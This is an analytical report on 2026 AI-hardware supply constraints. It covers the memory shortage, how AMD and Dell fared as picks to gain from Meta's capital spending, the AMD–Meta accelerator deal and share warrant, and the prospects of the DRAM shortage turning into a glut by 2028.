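Memory was probably the tightest limit on AI hardware for most of 2026. DRAM prices roughly quadrupled, while TSMC's gross margin slipped by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, to 66.4%. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because TSMC prefers stable prices and long relationships to charging as much as it can. Its chips could have been as scarce as memory without becoming much more expensive.

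The buyers' behaviour is stronger evidence that memory was a tighter limit than packaging. Nvidia considered eight-layer stacks, which would have spread the same memory over more accelerators. That helps only if Nvidia can get the extra processors and packaging. If packaging had been the tighter limit, it would have been better to put as much memory as possible on each accelerator. Nvidia's stock of parts and its new commitments were also largely for memory.

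The main limit varied across the industry and over the year. A shortage of CPUs held up some servers in the second quarter, and Microsoft spent less than planned in the third because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. TSMC was also short enough of 3-nanometre capacity to justify another factory. If SK Hynix and Micron start using their new DRAM capacity on schedule in 2027, processors or packaging could become the main limit for a time, because TSMC's extra Tainan factory and most of the Kinsus expansion won't be ready until 2028.

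## AMD, Dell and the other companies analysts picked to gain from Meta

On 28 January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for the year but didn't name the suppliers that would receive it, so analysts and financial writers had to work out which companies were likely to gain. They suggested many, including AMD and Dell, though the case for AMD was much better documented.

### Who picked whom

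Brokers' notes the next morning were largely about Meta's own shares. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, for example, each raised its price target for Meta (the share price an analyst expects, usually within a year) to $825, according to Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Meta (META)*.

Suggestions about which suppliers would gain from Meta's spending came mainly from financial websites. Bowman (2026), in *Meta Platforms Just Said It Will Spend $135 Billion on AI*, chose CoreWeave, which rents out computers full of Nvidia accelerators. Meta had agreed the previous September to pay CoreWeave $14 billion through 2031. Bowman expected at least some of Meta's 2026 capex to go to CoreWeave, but rent for computing normally counts as an operating expense.

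*Big Tech Will Spend $600B on AI in 2026*, an Investing.com article from 6 February 2026, picked Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and two energy companies. A week later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta, Amazon, and Goolge Lead a $700 Billion Capex Wave* suggested Broadcom, Micron and Bloom Energy. Barchart named AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom as companies that would gain from Alphabet's budget rather than Meta's.

Sherwood News named both AMD and Dell in an undated article about Microsoft's and Meta's spending, reasoning that bigger budgets mean more processors and more servers to hold them. AMD's shares were up more than 2% before the market opened, and Dell's were up 1.5%. But the article also reported a double-digit rise in CoreWeave's shares, while Bowman found that CoreWeave barely moved after Meta's January forecast. Sherwood was therefore probably describing an earlier quarter, so the article is weak evidence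 that anyone picked Dell because of Meta's 2026 budget.

Karl Ackerman of BNP Paribas expected the spending to help many hardware companies besides Nvidia and AMD, according to an undated summary by AllMind. Analysts at Evercore ISI, JPMorgan and other firms named makers of networking equipment, memory and disk drives as beneficiaries. This summary may also predate January.

Many of these writers and firms stood to gain from optimism. Bowman owned shares in CoreWeave, Meta and Nvidia. The Motley Fool, which published the article, held Meta and Nvidia shares and sells a stock-picking service. It advertised the service on the same page, noting that CoreWeave was not among the service's ten best stocks. Investing.com's owner may receive money from the advertisers on its pages. Large banks earn commissions when clients trade, and fees when the companies they cover sell shares or bonds. These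 interests are a reason to check the picks against later results, though they don't make any pick wrong.

Fortune (2026) reported on 29 January that some analysts expected capex growth to start slowing that year. Meta's capex growth did not slow. It was 84% in 2025, and the company's October guidance implies 87–101% in 2026.

### The agreement between AMD and Meta

The case for AMD became much stronger four weeks after Meta's forecast. On 24 February, AMD (2026) announced that Meta would install up to 6 gigawatts of its Instinct accelerators over several product generations. Six gigawatts is roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. This figure doesn't fix the number of chips, because later accelerators may each use more power.

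The first gigawatt will use a custom version of AMD's MI450 accelerator. TSMC makes the MI450 on its 2-nanometre process, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026). Meta contributed to the design, which suits inference (running a finished AI model for users), according to Khaleej Times' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta*. AMD's first deal of this size, also for 6 gigawatts, was with OpenAI in October 2025.

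Meta will receive the accelerators in Helios racks, cabinets that each combine 72 accelerators with AMD's newest server CPUs, known as Venice, and the networking that lets them work as one computer. AMD and Meta developed the rack through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Nvidia already sells its accelerators in complete racks, so AMD needed its own to compete for the largest orders.

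Fortune (2026) valued the deal at up to $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Expands Meta AI Deal* reports that AMD expects "significant double-digit billions" of revenue for each gigawatt, which is consistent with Fortune's estimate. Both figures are imprecise, and the total could be lower because Meta could take less than 6 gigawatts.

AMD began shipping Helios systems in the second half of 2026, as planned. On 27 October it announced that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). AMD expected a wider deployment "in the near future". A week later AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that customers including Meta were already running their latest models on Helios (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).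 Both accounts can be true if Meta had only a few systems at first.

Most of the deliveries are still to come. AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, and that total covers OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic as well as Meta.

### The share warrant

AMD also gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, so Meta would pay $1.6 million for about a tenth of the company. To get them all, Meta and AMD have to meet several conditions:

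- AMD has to ship the accelerators. The first part of the warrant vests, or becomes Meta's, with the first gigawatt, and the rest vests in stages up to 6 gigawatts.
- AMD's share price has to reach certain levels, with the last one at $600.
- Meta has to achieve technical and commercial milestones before it can use the warrant.

The warrant expires in February 2031, according to ICT Business. Meta would have to take about 1.4 gigawatts a year from the first installations onward to earn all of it.

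If the last part vests at a share price of $600, Meta's 160 million shares will be worth $96 billion, almost as much as Fortune's estimate of the whole order. Meta would in effect get back most of what it paid for the chips. AMD would issue new shares rather than pay cash, so the cost would fall on its other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink by about 9%.

AMD's other shareholders will still gain if the order adds more to the company's value than the 9% or so they give up. AMD's shares rose 8% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors expected it to. Meta would receive all the shares in its warrant only if AMD's share price rose well above that day's level. But OpenAI holds a warrant of the same size, and the two together could reduce other shareholders' stake in AMD by about 16%.

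The warrants already complicate AMD's accounts. In the third quarter, AMD recorded a $1.097 billion change in the value of what it owes customers under the warrants (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). AMD excludes this from its adjusted profit because it involves no cash. The exclusion is common practice, but it makes sales to Meta and OpenAI look more profitable than they are for AMD's shareholders. Adjusted earnings were $2.09 a share in the quarter, against $1.46 under standard accounting rules, although the warrants explain only part of the gap.

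In October AMD agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta's share sale, and Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion. Meta wanted to raise $35 billion at once and up to $95 billion in all, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026). A supplier that finances its customer can make demand look stronger than it is. Here the effect is probably small, because AMD's $1 billion is less than 1% of Meta's capex for the year and investors asked for about five times as many ordinary shares as Meta was selling. AMD has also promised to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Wheatley's *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (2026). That is a bigger commitment, to a customer with a much shorter record of profits.

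### AMD's results

AMD's revenue and operating margin rose in the second and third quarters of 2026. The first row of the table comes from AMD (May 2026) and the second from AMD (August 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $10.3bn | $1.5bn | 15% |
| Second | $11.5bn | $2.0bn | 17% |
| Third | $13.4bn | $2.8bn | 21% |
| Fourth (forecast) | about $17bn | – | – |

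AMD's data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion of the third-quarter revenue, 97% more than a year earlier. AMD expects its AI revenue to overtake its server-CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), so CPUs, rather than accelerators, must still have accounted for more than half of the $8.5 billion.

AMD attributes much of the demand for CPUs to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and do much of their work on ordinary processors. Meta has added to this demand by running its agent, Muse, partly on AMD's CPUs. It has installed millions of AMD's CPUs over several generations. AMD doesn't publish how much Meta spends with it.

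In early November AMD forecast that its revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027. If it meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, so 2027 revenue would be about $94 billion or more. At $17 billion per gigawatt, the planned 3 gigawatts would bring in about $50 billion of the 2027 total. The forecast therefore depends heavily on customers having buildings and electricity ready in time. Su told analysts that AMD knows which data centres the accelerators will go to.

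Su said AMD had secured more wafers, packaging and memory, but that demand still exceeded supply. Memory costs are among the pressures on AMD's profits, and the company expects its adjusted gross margin to slip from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*.

The memory shortage is hurting AMD's PC and gaming business more. The business's sales fell by 8% from a year earlier, mostly because AMD sold fewer chips for games consoles. Sales of PC chips still grew, but higher memory prices slowed PC sales late in the quarter, and AMD is planning for the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027.

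### What Dell sells, and to whom

Dell builds servers from accelerators, CPUs and memory that it buys from other companies. It designs the servers and their cooling, assembles them into racks, tests each rack before shipping, and then installs and maintains it. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, says the company can have a rack running within six hours of delivery (Dell Technologies, 2026). That speed matters to a customer that has borrowed money to buy accelerators, because it earns nothing from them until they work.

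Hyperscalers need this service less. Meta has its own hardware engineers and can order machines built to its designs from manufacturers such as Quanta. Verdict reported that in November 2025 Clarke described Dell's likely AI customers as "neocloud, sovereign and enterprise". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, and sovereign customers are governments and government-backed projects. CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI are among the best-known buyers of Dell's AI servers.

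Meta is not on that list, and Dell has not identified it as a large buyer of AI servers. Some of Meta's money probably reaches Dell indirectly, since Meta rents computing from CoreWeave. Dell is also connected to AMD's business from 2026, as one of the companies preparing to sell Helios racks. But neither link shows that Meta's January budget had much to do with Dell's growth.

That growth was still extraordinary. The table's 2025 AI server figures come from Futurum Group's *Dell Technologies Q3 FY 2026*.

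| Dell | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $27.0bn | $54.9bn |
| New AI server orders | $12.3bn | $60.2bn |
| AI server sales | $5.6bn | $22.0bn |
| AI server backlog | $18.4bn | $132.3bn |
| Operating margin, servers and storage | 12% | 17% |

Dell would need six quarters to deliver the orders in its backlog at the October quarter's pace. Clarke says Dell checked every new order for the customer's finances and its access to land and power. Those checks reduce the risk of cancellations, but a neocloud that relies on borrowing could still lose its funding after passing them and before delivery. Rising memory prices also inflate the value of the backlog by making the same server more expensive.

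Dell raised its forecast for AI server sales from $74 billion to $78 billion for the fiscal year ending around the end of January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026). It also raised its total revenue forecast from $192 billion to $202 billion, with AI servers accounting for $4 billion of the $10 billion increase.

Much of the rest probably comes from ordinary servers. Sales of ordinary servers and networking equipment rose 235% to $15.0 billion in the October quarter. Clarke gave several reasons for this, including customers replacing old machines to free up space and power, and new demand for CPUs to run AI agents (杨, 2026, *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元*). CPU-based servers for AI inference were the fastest-growing type, and they sell for about twice as much as traditional business servers. Clarke expects the gap between demand and supply to be wider in 2027 than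 in 2026.

### How Dell passed on its memory costs

Higher memory prices probably account for a large part of the rise in sales of ordinary servers. Server DRAM cost several times as much as a year earlier, and Dell's margin shows that the company did not absorb the increase.

Suppose a server costs Dell $100 to make and sell, and Dell charges $114, for a margin of about 12%. Memory then adds $50 to the cost. If Dell raises its price by the same $50, to $164, it still earns $14, but its margin falls to 8.5%. To reach the 17% margin it actually earned, Dell would have to charge about $181.

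Dell's real margin also rose because it sold more expensive types of server and spread its office and research costs over far more revenue. It may have gained, too, from memory it bought before prices rose. Its inventories grew from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). Buying parts early and selling at current prices earns extra profit while prices climb. That profit disappears when prices level off, and becomes a loss if they fall far enough before Dell has used up its stock.

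Dell found it harder to pass memory costs on to PC buyers than to customers who were short of servers. Revenue in its PC division rose by 3%, but operating profit fell by 6% and the operating margin fell from about 6.0% to 5.5%. Sales to consumers dropped by 15%.

### What $1 billion of extra sales is worth

The same increase in sales adds much more to profit at some suppliers than at others. The table applies each company's latest operating margin to $1 billion of sales. The last column instead divides the past year's increase in profit by the increase in sales, which is a better guide to how much profit additional sales add.

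| Seller | Latest margin | Profit on $1bn at that margin | Profit per extra $1bn over the past year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dell, servers and storage | 17% | $169m | about $190m |
| AMD, whole company | 21% | $212m | about $380m |
| AMD, data-centre business | 34% | $337m | about $430m |
| SK Hynix | 80% | $800m | – |

AMD earns a higher margin on extra sales than it does on average because it doesn't have to design a chip again for each new customer. Dell has to buy another set of parts for every server, so its extra sales are only slightly more profitable than its existing ones. A memory maker's profit on extra revenue depends on where the revenue comes from. If it comes from selling the same chips at a higher price, nearly all of it is profit.

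The fairest comparison is between the figures for Dell's servers and AMD's data-centre business, because both leave out some company-wide costs that the figure for AMD as a whole includes. Neither AMD figure includes the dilution from AMD's warrants, so both overstate what AMD's existing shareholders gain from a sale to Meta.

Dell's profit rose more than AMD's because Dell added far more in sales, though it earned less on each dollar. Operating profit from Dell's servers and storage rose by about $5.4 billion between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026, while profit at AMD's data-centre business rose by about $1.8 billion over roughly the same period.

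### How the picks turned out

The four hyperscalers' capex was 84% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, so a supplier that merely kept its share of their budgets would have increased its sales to them by about that much.

By this measure, AMD did only a little better than the general rise. Its data-centre sales grew by 97%, and much of that growth came from CPUs rather than the accelerators Meta had ordered. AMD's forecast for 2027 is more impressive, since market forecasts expect cloud companies' capex to grow by somewhat over 60%. If AMD meets its forecast, it will have taken a larger share of the spending.

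Dell clearly beat the general rise, with server and storage sales up by 198%. Higher memory prices inflated that figure, but Dell's profits rose even faster. Analysts who picked Dell in January were right about the company, but their reasoning held up less well if it depended on Meta, because Dell mostly describes other customers.

Share prices are a harsher test because they already reflect the growth investors expect. The table's starting figures are approximate closes from 28 January, just before Meta reported. The later share prices are from 3 November and come from FinancialContent's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026). The later figure for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is from 24 November.

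| | 28 January 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | about $253 | $483.90 | +91% |
| Micron | about $435 | $855.10 | +97% |
| Nvidia | about $192 | $206.69 | +8% |
| S&P 500 | about 6,980 | 7,202 | +3% |

AMD's shares beat the index by so much that the three-week gap between the two November dates makes little difference to the comparison. Nvidia's shares rose by only 8%, so AMD's gain did not simply reflect a rise across the market or the AI industry. Shares in Intel, the other main seller of server CPUs, fell by more than 30% in a day at the end of October after it gave a weak forecast and investors doubted that it could meet demand.

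Micron, the memory maker that 24/7 Wall St. picked in February, did slightly better than AMD.

The Investing.com article called Nvidia the most direct beneficiary of the spending and cited a Goldman Sachs price target of $250, 39% above the price at the time. Nvidia's sales grew as forecast, with revenue roughly doubling over the year. But nine months after the article, and before Nvidia's chief executive resigned, its shares had risen by well under half of the gain the target implied.

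Some of the picks were bound to do well, because the articles and notes together named well over a dozen companies in a year when the four largest buyers raised their budgets by almost 80%. A prediction that AMD would "gain from Meta" also includes no figure that later results could prove wrong. The agreement between the two companies is easier to test, because Meta earns the first part of its warrant only after AMD has shipped a full gigawatt of accelerators. The first racks were still in testing in late October.

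## What could turn the shortage into a glut

Micron's and AMD's shares almost doubled between January and November 2026, partly because investors expected demand for chips to keep exceeding supply. The previous two memory shortages ended with prices down by about two thirds.

### How a shortage produces a glut

Alex He traces the memory industry's booms and busts back to the 1990s in *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. A boom starts when demand outgrows supply and prices rise. The makers then earn far more than they need to run their factories and spend some of the surplus on new ones. Building takes two years or more, during which prices stay high and the makers keep approving projects. They all respond to the same prices, so much of their new output arrives at about the same time.

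Prices can then fall below the cost of production. Most memory follows common standards, so buyers can switch to whichever maker charges less. A maker also pays for its factory before it sells the first chip. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make, including $4 of depreciation on the factory. At a price of $7, the maker loses $3 on every chip it sells, but it would lose $4 for each chip it didn't make, because the depreciation continues. So it keeps producing, as do its rivals, until the losses or stocks of unsold chips become too large.

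Buyers' stockpiles make swings in orders larger. A cloud company that uses 100 memory modules a quarter might store another 100 because it fears a shortage. If it stops worrying and cuts the stockpile to 50, it buys only 50 modules that quarter, although it still uses 100. American cloud companies stockpiled DRAM in 2026, so their orders could drop sharply even while all their servers are busy. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, a Counterpoint analysis, Hwang (2026) also warned that server buyers might start ordering the same chips twice, as phone makers had done earlier in the year.

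### The last two busts

In 2018 cloud companies began using up the memory they had stockpiled during the previous shortage. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs fell from about $8.20 that September to about $2.80 at the end of 2019. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all stayed profitable because they had entered the downturn with high margins.

The next downturn was much worse. Many people had bought PCs and phones early in the pandemic and did not need new ones, so orders collapsed in 2022. By the first quarter of 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025). All three makers lost money that year. Samsung had said in October 2022 that it would not cut production, but it reversed that decision in April 2023.

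| | 2018–19 | 2021–23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip | about $8.20 to $2.80 (−66%) | about $4.10 to $1.30 (−68%) |
| SK Hynix, operating result | profit of 20.8tn won in 2018, 2.7tn in 2019 | profit of 6.8tn won in 2022, loss of 7.7tn in 2023 |
| Samsung, chip division | profit of 44.6tn won in 2018, 14.0tn in 2019 | profit of 23.8tn won in 2022, loss of 14.9tn in 2023 |
| Micron, fiscal years | profit of $15.0bn in 2018, $7.4bn in 2019 | profit of $9.7bn in 2022, loss of $5.7bn in 2023 |
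| Example of a capex cut | SK Hynix, from about 17tn to 13tn won | Micron, from about $12bn to $7bn |

The same DDR4 chip cost about $13 in March 2026, ten times its 2023 low. Part of that rise is specific to DDR4, which the big makers are abandoning. But the 2023 cuts probably also contributed to the current shortage, because factories that makers didn't start building that year could not produce memory in 2026.

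A two-thirds fall in prices would do less damage this time, at least at first, because SK Hynix's margins are now wide enough to keep it profitable even then.

### The makers' case for a longer shortage

SK Hynix warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028. 鲍 reports that Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and can't see when supply and demand will balance again.

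Their argument rests on the slow growth of supply and on the new take-or-pay contracts, which they think have changed the business itself. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, agrees that boom and bust is giving way to a business based on contracts, but only "for now". An undated issue of TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes memory as still fundamentally cyclical but less so than before, because buyers can't treat most HBM as a commodity.

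All three makers benefit if customers and investors believe their forecasts. A customer that expects years of shortage is more likely to order early, sign a five-year contract and pay a deposit, and an investor who expects it will pay more for the shares. Samsung's forecast is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is partly a summary of other forecasts. 권 reports that Samsung told investors it had drawn on the views of several research firms.

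The makers are backing their forecasts with money, and Micron would hardly plan more than $50 billion of capex in fiscal 2027 if it expected a glut in 2028. But the forecasts could still be wrong. Earlier booms ended when each maker believed in the demand and built for it, and together they built too much.

IDC (2026), a market-research firm, attributes part of the shortage to makers deliberately putting profit ahead of volume. If so, they could end that part by choosing to produce more. Restraint among the three large makers can break down when one of them tries to win customers from the others.

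### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the three companies mostly expect the market to turn in 2028 or 2029. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts the makers' forecasts with TrendForce's, which is for prices to level off in 2027 and drop in 2028. "Years earlier" is true only in comparison with SK Hynix's forecast. TrendForce expects the first broad price fall in early 2028, less than a year before the end of the period for which Samsung expects tight supply.

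Counterpoint reached a similar view. In March, Hwang (2026) wrote in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* that 2028 was the likely turning point, as new factories begin to raise output. In September, Hwang thought a gradual price decline unlikely for at least another year and a half, or before about spring 2028. Hwang expected an even sharper rise in supply by then, but remained optimistic about memory sales.

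Two forecasts from Asia give later dates. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells modules, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will catch up before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Team Group benefits if customers hurry to buy. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*).

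Gartner published the longest-range independent forecast in February. *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) predicted that DRAM would stay in short supply through 2030 and NAND through 2027. Memory makers have since raised their budgets substantially, and the NAND forecast already looks doubtful.

The disagreement will be settled first in NAND. TrendForce expects NAND output to grow by 25–30% in 2027 and calls that an oversupply, 권 reports. Micron expects industry shipments to grow by a mid-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028, but expects supply to be tight in both years. Their supply figures are nearly the same, so they must disagree about demand. TrendForce's forecast is the better guide for now because it is two months newer and accounts for the cuts in Chinese orders. If NAND contract prices fall in the first quarter of 2027, Micron's confidence about DRAM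 will also deserve less weight.

Even TrendForce expects no DRAM glut in 2027. It forecasts that DRAM revenue will grow 69% that year, to $1.15 trillion. Lower prices in 2028 would not by themselves be a glut.

Investors have been less convinced that the shortage will last. A rally in memory shares stalled in July over fears of a DRAM glut (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). SK Hynix's shares rose on the day it warned of a shortage until 2030, but they were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak.

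### The buyers are running short of spare cash

The hyperscalers pay for most of their data centres with cash from their own businesses, and little of that cash is now left over. In the 12 months to September 2026 the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was $62.4 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. It had been $150.6 billion in the 12 months to June and $209.1 billion a year earlier.

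Most of the fall is very recent. A 12-month total drops one old quarter whenever it adds a new one, so the third quarter of 2026 must have been about $88 billion worse than the third quarter of 2025. Another change of that size would make the 12-month total negative. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, although Alphabet's figure looks slightly worse than it otherwise would because the company paid a European Commission fine.

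If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, that would be about $270 billion more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. Their free cash flow over the past year would cover less than a quarter of the increase. The rest would have to come from higher earnings, borrowing or new shares. Amazon told investors, "We can fund this plan," and expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

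Interest costs alone are unlikely to stop the spending. Borrowing $200 billion at 5% would cost $10 billion a year, about 1.4% of a $730 billion budget. Lenders' and shareholders' willingness to wait for a return is a tighter limit, especially for Oracle and the neoclouds, which have less cash of their own. The International Monetary Fund has warned that rising debt, concentrated risk and circular financing could make a fall in AI-related share prices worse, according to Yicai's *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报* (2026). The consultancy Oxford Economics thinks worries about AI financing could push up borrowing costs before the boom ends.

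If American technology companies slow their AI spending in 2027, South Korea's central bank expects the country's chip exports to be $50–100 billion lower than it had forecast. This is a mild case because it assumes that chip prices fall by only 10%. Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). At that rate, even the bank's higher figure is less than two months of exports. If prices halved and volumes stayed at October's level, exports would fall by about $340 billion a year.

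### Late buildings and cancelled orders

Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October is poor evidence of weakening demand, since the company blamed late deliveries of outside capacity and the cut was only 3% of its guidance. But late buildings can delay memory orders, and if many are late, memory makers could have a few weak quarters while the hyperscalers' customers are still waiting for computing power.

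Cloud companies in China have already cut their orders for solid-state drives, partly because they had too few GPUs, 권 reports. Some also ordered less DRAM but kept the volumes in their long-term contracts unchanged. North American companies could buy what they gave up because only one group of buyers had cut back. If the four hyperscalers cut their orders together, no other buyers could make up the difference.

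Politics could also slow construction. Korea's main share index fell by more than 10% in the three trading days after the American midterm elections in November because investors feared that the United States might restrict the building of AI data centres. Lee (2026), in *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs*, notes that the effect in 2027 would depend on whether any limits applied to projects already under way. Limits that applied only to new sites would reduce memory orders later, around the time the new factories open.

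### How much memory China can add

Lin (2026) reports in *CXMT reaches 7.67% DRAM share with US$4.4B IPO, 2028 tech roadmap* that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 7.67% of the market by July. Shilov (2026) reports in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* that the company wants 30% by 2030.

That target looks out of reach. If the whole market grows by 19% a year, as Omdia forecasts, it will double between 2026 and 2030. CXMT would have to increase its output almost eightfold over the same period, or by about 67% a year. *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026) describes a much smaller expansion, since industry estimates already put CXMT above 200,000 wafers a month in 2025.

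CXMT has plenty of money. It made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in the first half of 2026, and its gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). That profit is more than it raised from investors in its share sale, which Lin puts at $4.4 billion and TechNews's *中國記憶體擴產推進* (2026) puts at 57.9 billion yuan, or about $8 billion.

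Getting machines is the harder problem for CXMT. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China and restrict other advanced equipment, which Shilov considers the main limit on CXMT's plans. Without EUV, CXMT needs more steps to print the finest patterns, so each factory produces less. TechNews reports that people in the industry expect usable output to take time, because CXMT still has to build the capacity and improve its yields.

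CXMT could nevertheless affect prices well before 2030. If it doubled its output by 2028, the increase would equal about 8% of the world's 2026 supply. Most of that would be ordinary DRAM, the product whose price has risen most. The effect may come sooner in NAND, because YMTC, China's main flash maker, has already risen to third by volume, according to Hwang's September analysis.

### Designs that need less memory

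High prices have led buyers to fit smaller modules in servers and consider shorter HBM stacks. Hwang reports that some are also recycling DRAM from old data-centre machines. Micron said in September that memory per server was growing slightly more slowly than it had expected. TrendForce expects phone and PC makers to put less storage in each device in 2027.

Hwang argues that these savings don't indicate weaker demand. That is true of smaller modules, which buyers choose mostly because memory is expensive. If prices fell, many buyers would go back to larger modules, and their extra orders would limit the fall. The savings therefore make a severe glut somewhat less likely.

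More efficient software could reduce demand even after prices fall, because companies would keep using it. Meta expects to make its Muse agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta then ran the same number of tasks, it would need far fewer servers and much less memory. But it expects cheaper tasks to make Muse profitable, which would give it a reason to run many more of them. So far in the AI boom, demand has risen as efficiency has improved. Efficiency gains would hurt memory makers only if efficiency started to improve faster than use grew.

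### A scenario for 2028

A simple calculation shows how fast DRAM demand has to grow to keep pace with supply from the new factories. Supply and demand are measured in bits, with 2026 supply set at 100.

- **Starting shortage.** Demand in 2026 is 102. This is the upper end of the 1–2% shortfall in DoNews' *DRAM供给持续紧张，NAND将于2027下半年趋宽松* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TrendForce forecast and therefore a weak source.
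- **New capacity.** Hwang expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% over 2026–28. The calculation spreads this as 14% in 2026, 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, because most of the new factories start late in the period.
- **Bits from each unit of capacity.** These grow by 8% a year, an assumption that combines the gains from finer processes with the losses from making more HBM.
- **Demand.** It grows by either 19% a year, Omdia's forecast, or 30%. The higher rate assumes that server shipments grow by 18%, in line with Micron's forecast for 2027, and memory per server by 10%. Applying it to phones and PCs as well is generous.

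| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply | 100 | 119 | 154 |
| Demand, growing by 19% a year | 102 | 121 | 144 |
| Surplus or shortage | −2% | −2% | +7% |
| Demand, growing by 30% a year | 102 | 133 | 172 |
| Surplus or shortage | −2% | −10% | −11% |

Supply and demand would balance in 2028 if demand grew by about 23% a year. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s in 2026, so demand would have to keep growing at nearly that pace for two more years. SK Hynix cites Omdia's forecast of 19% growth as evidence of how much memory the world will need, but on these assumptions that rate would produce a surplus.

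The surplus almost disappears if bits per unit of capacity grow by 5% a year instead of 8%. It also disappears if true demand in 2026 was 110, which is possible because high prices discouraged many buyers. On the other hand, Hwang's 50% may describe growth from 2026 to 2028 alone. Supply would then reach 175 in 2028, slightly more than demand even if demand grows by 30% a year.

A surplus of 7% over a year equals about three and a half weeks of demand, which is small compared with the 31 weeks of stock in early 2023. Buyers could more than double the surplus by using up four weeks of their own stocks in the same year.
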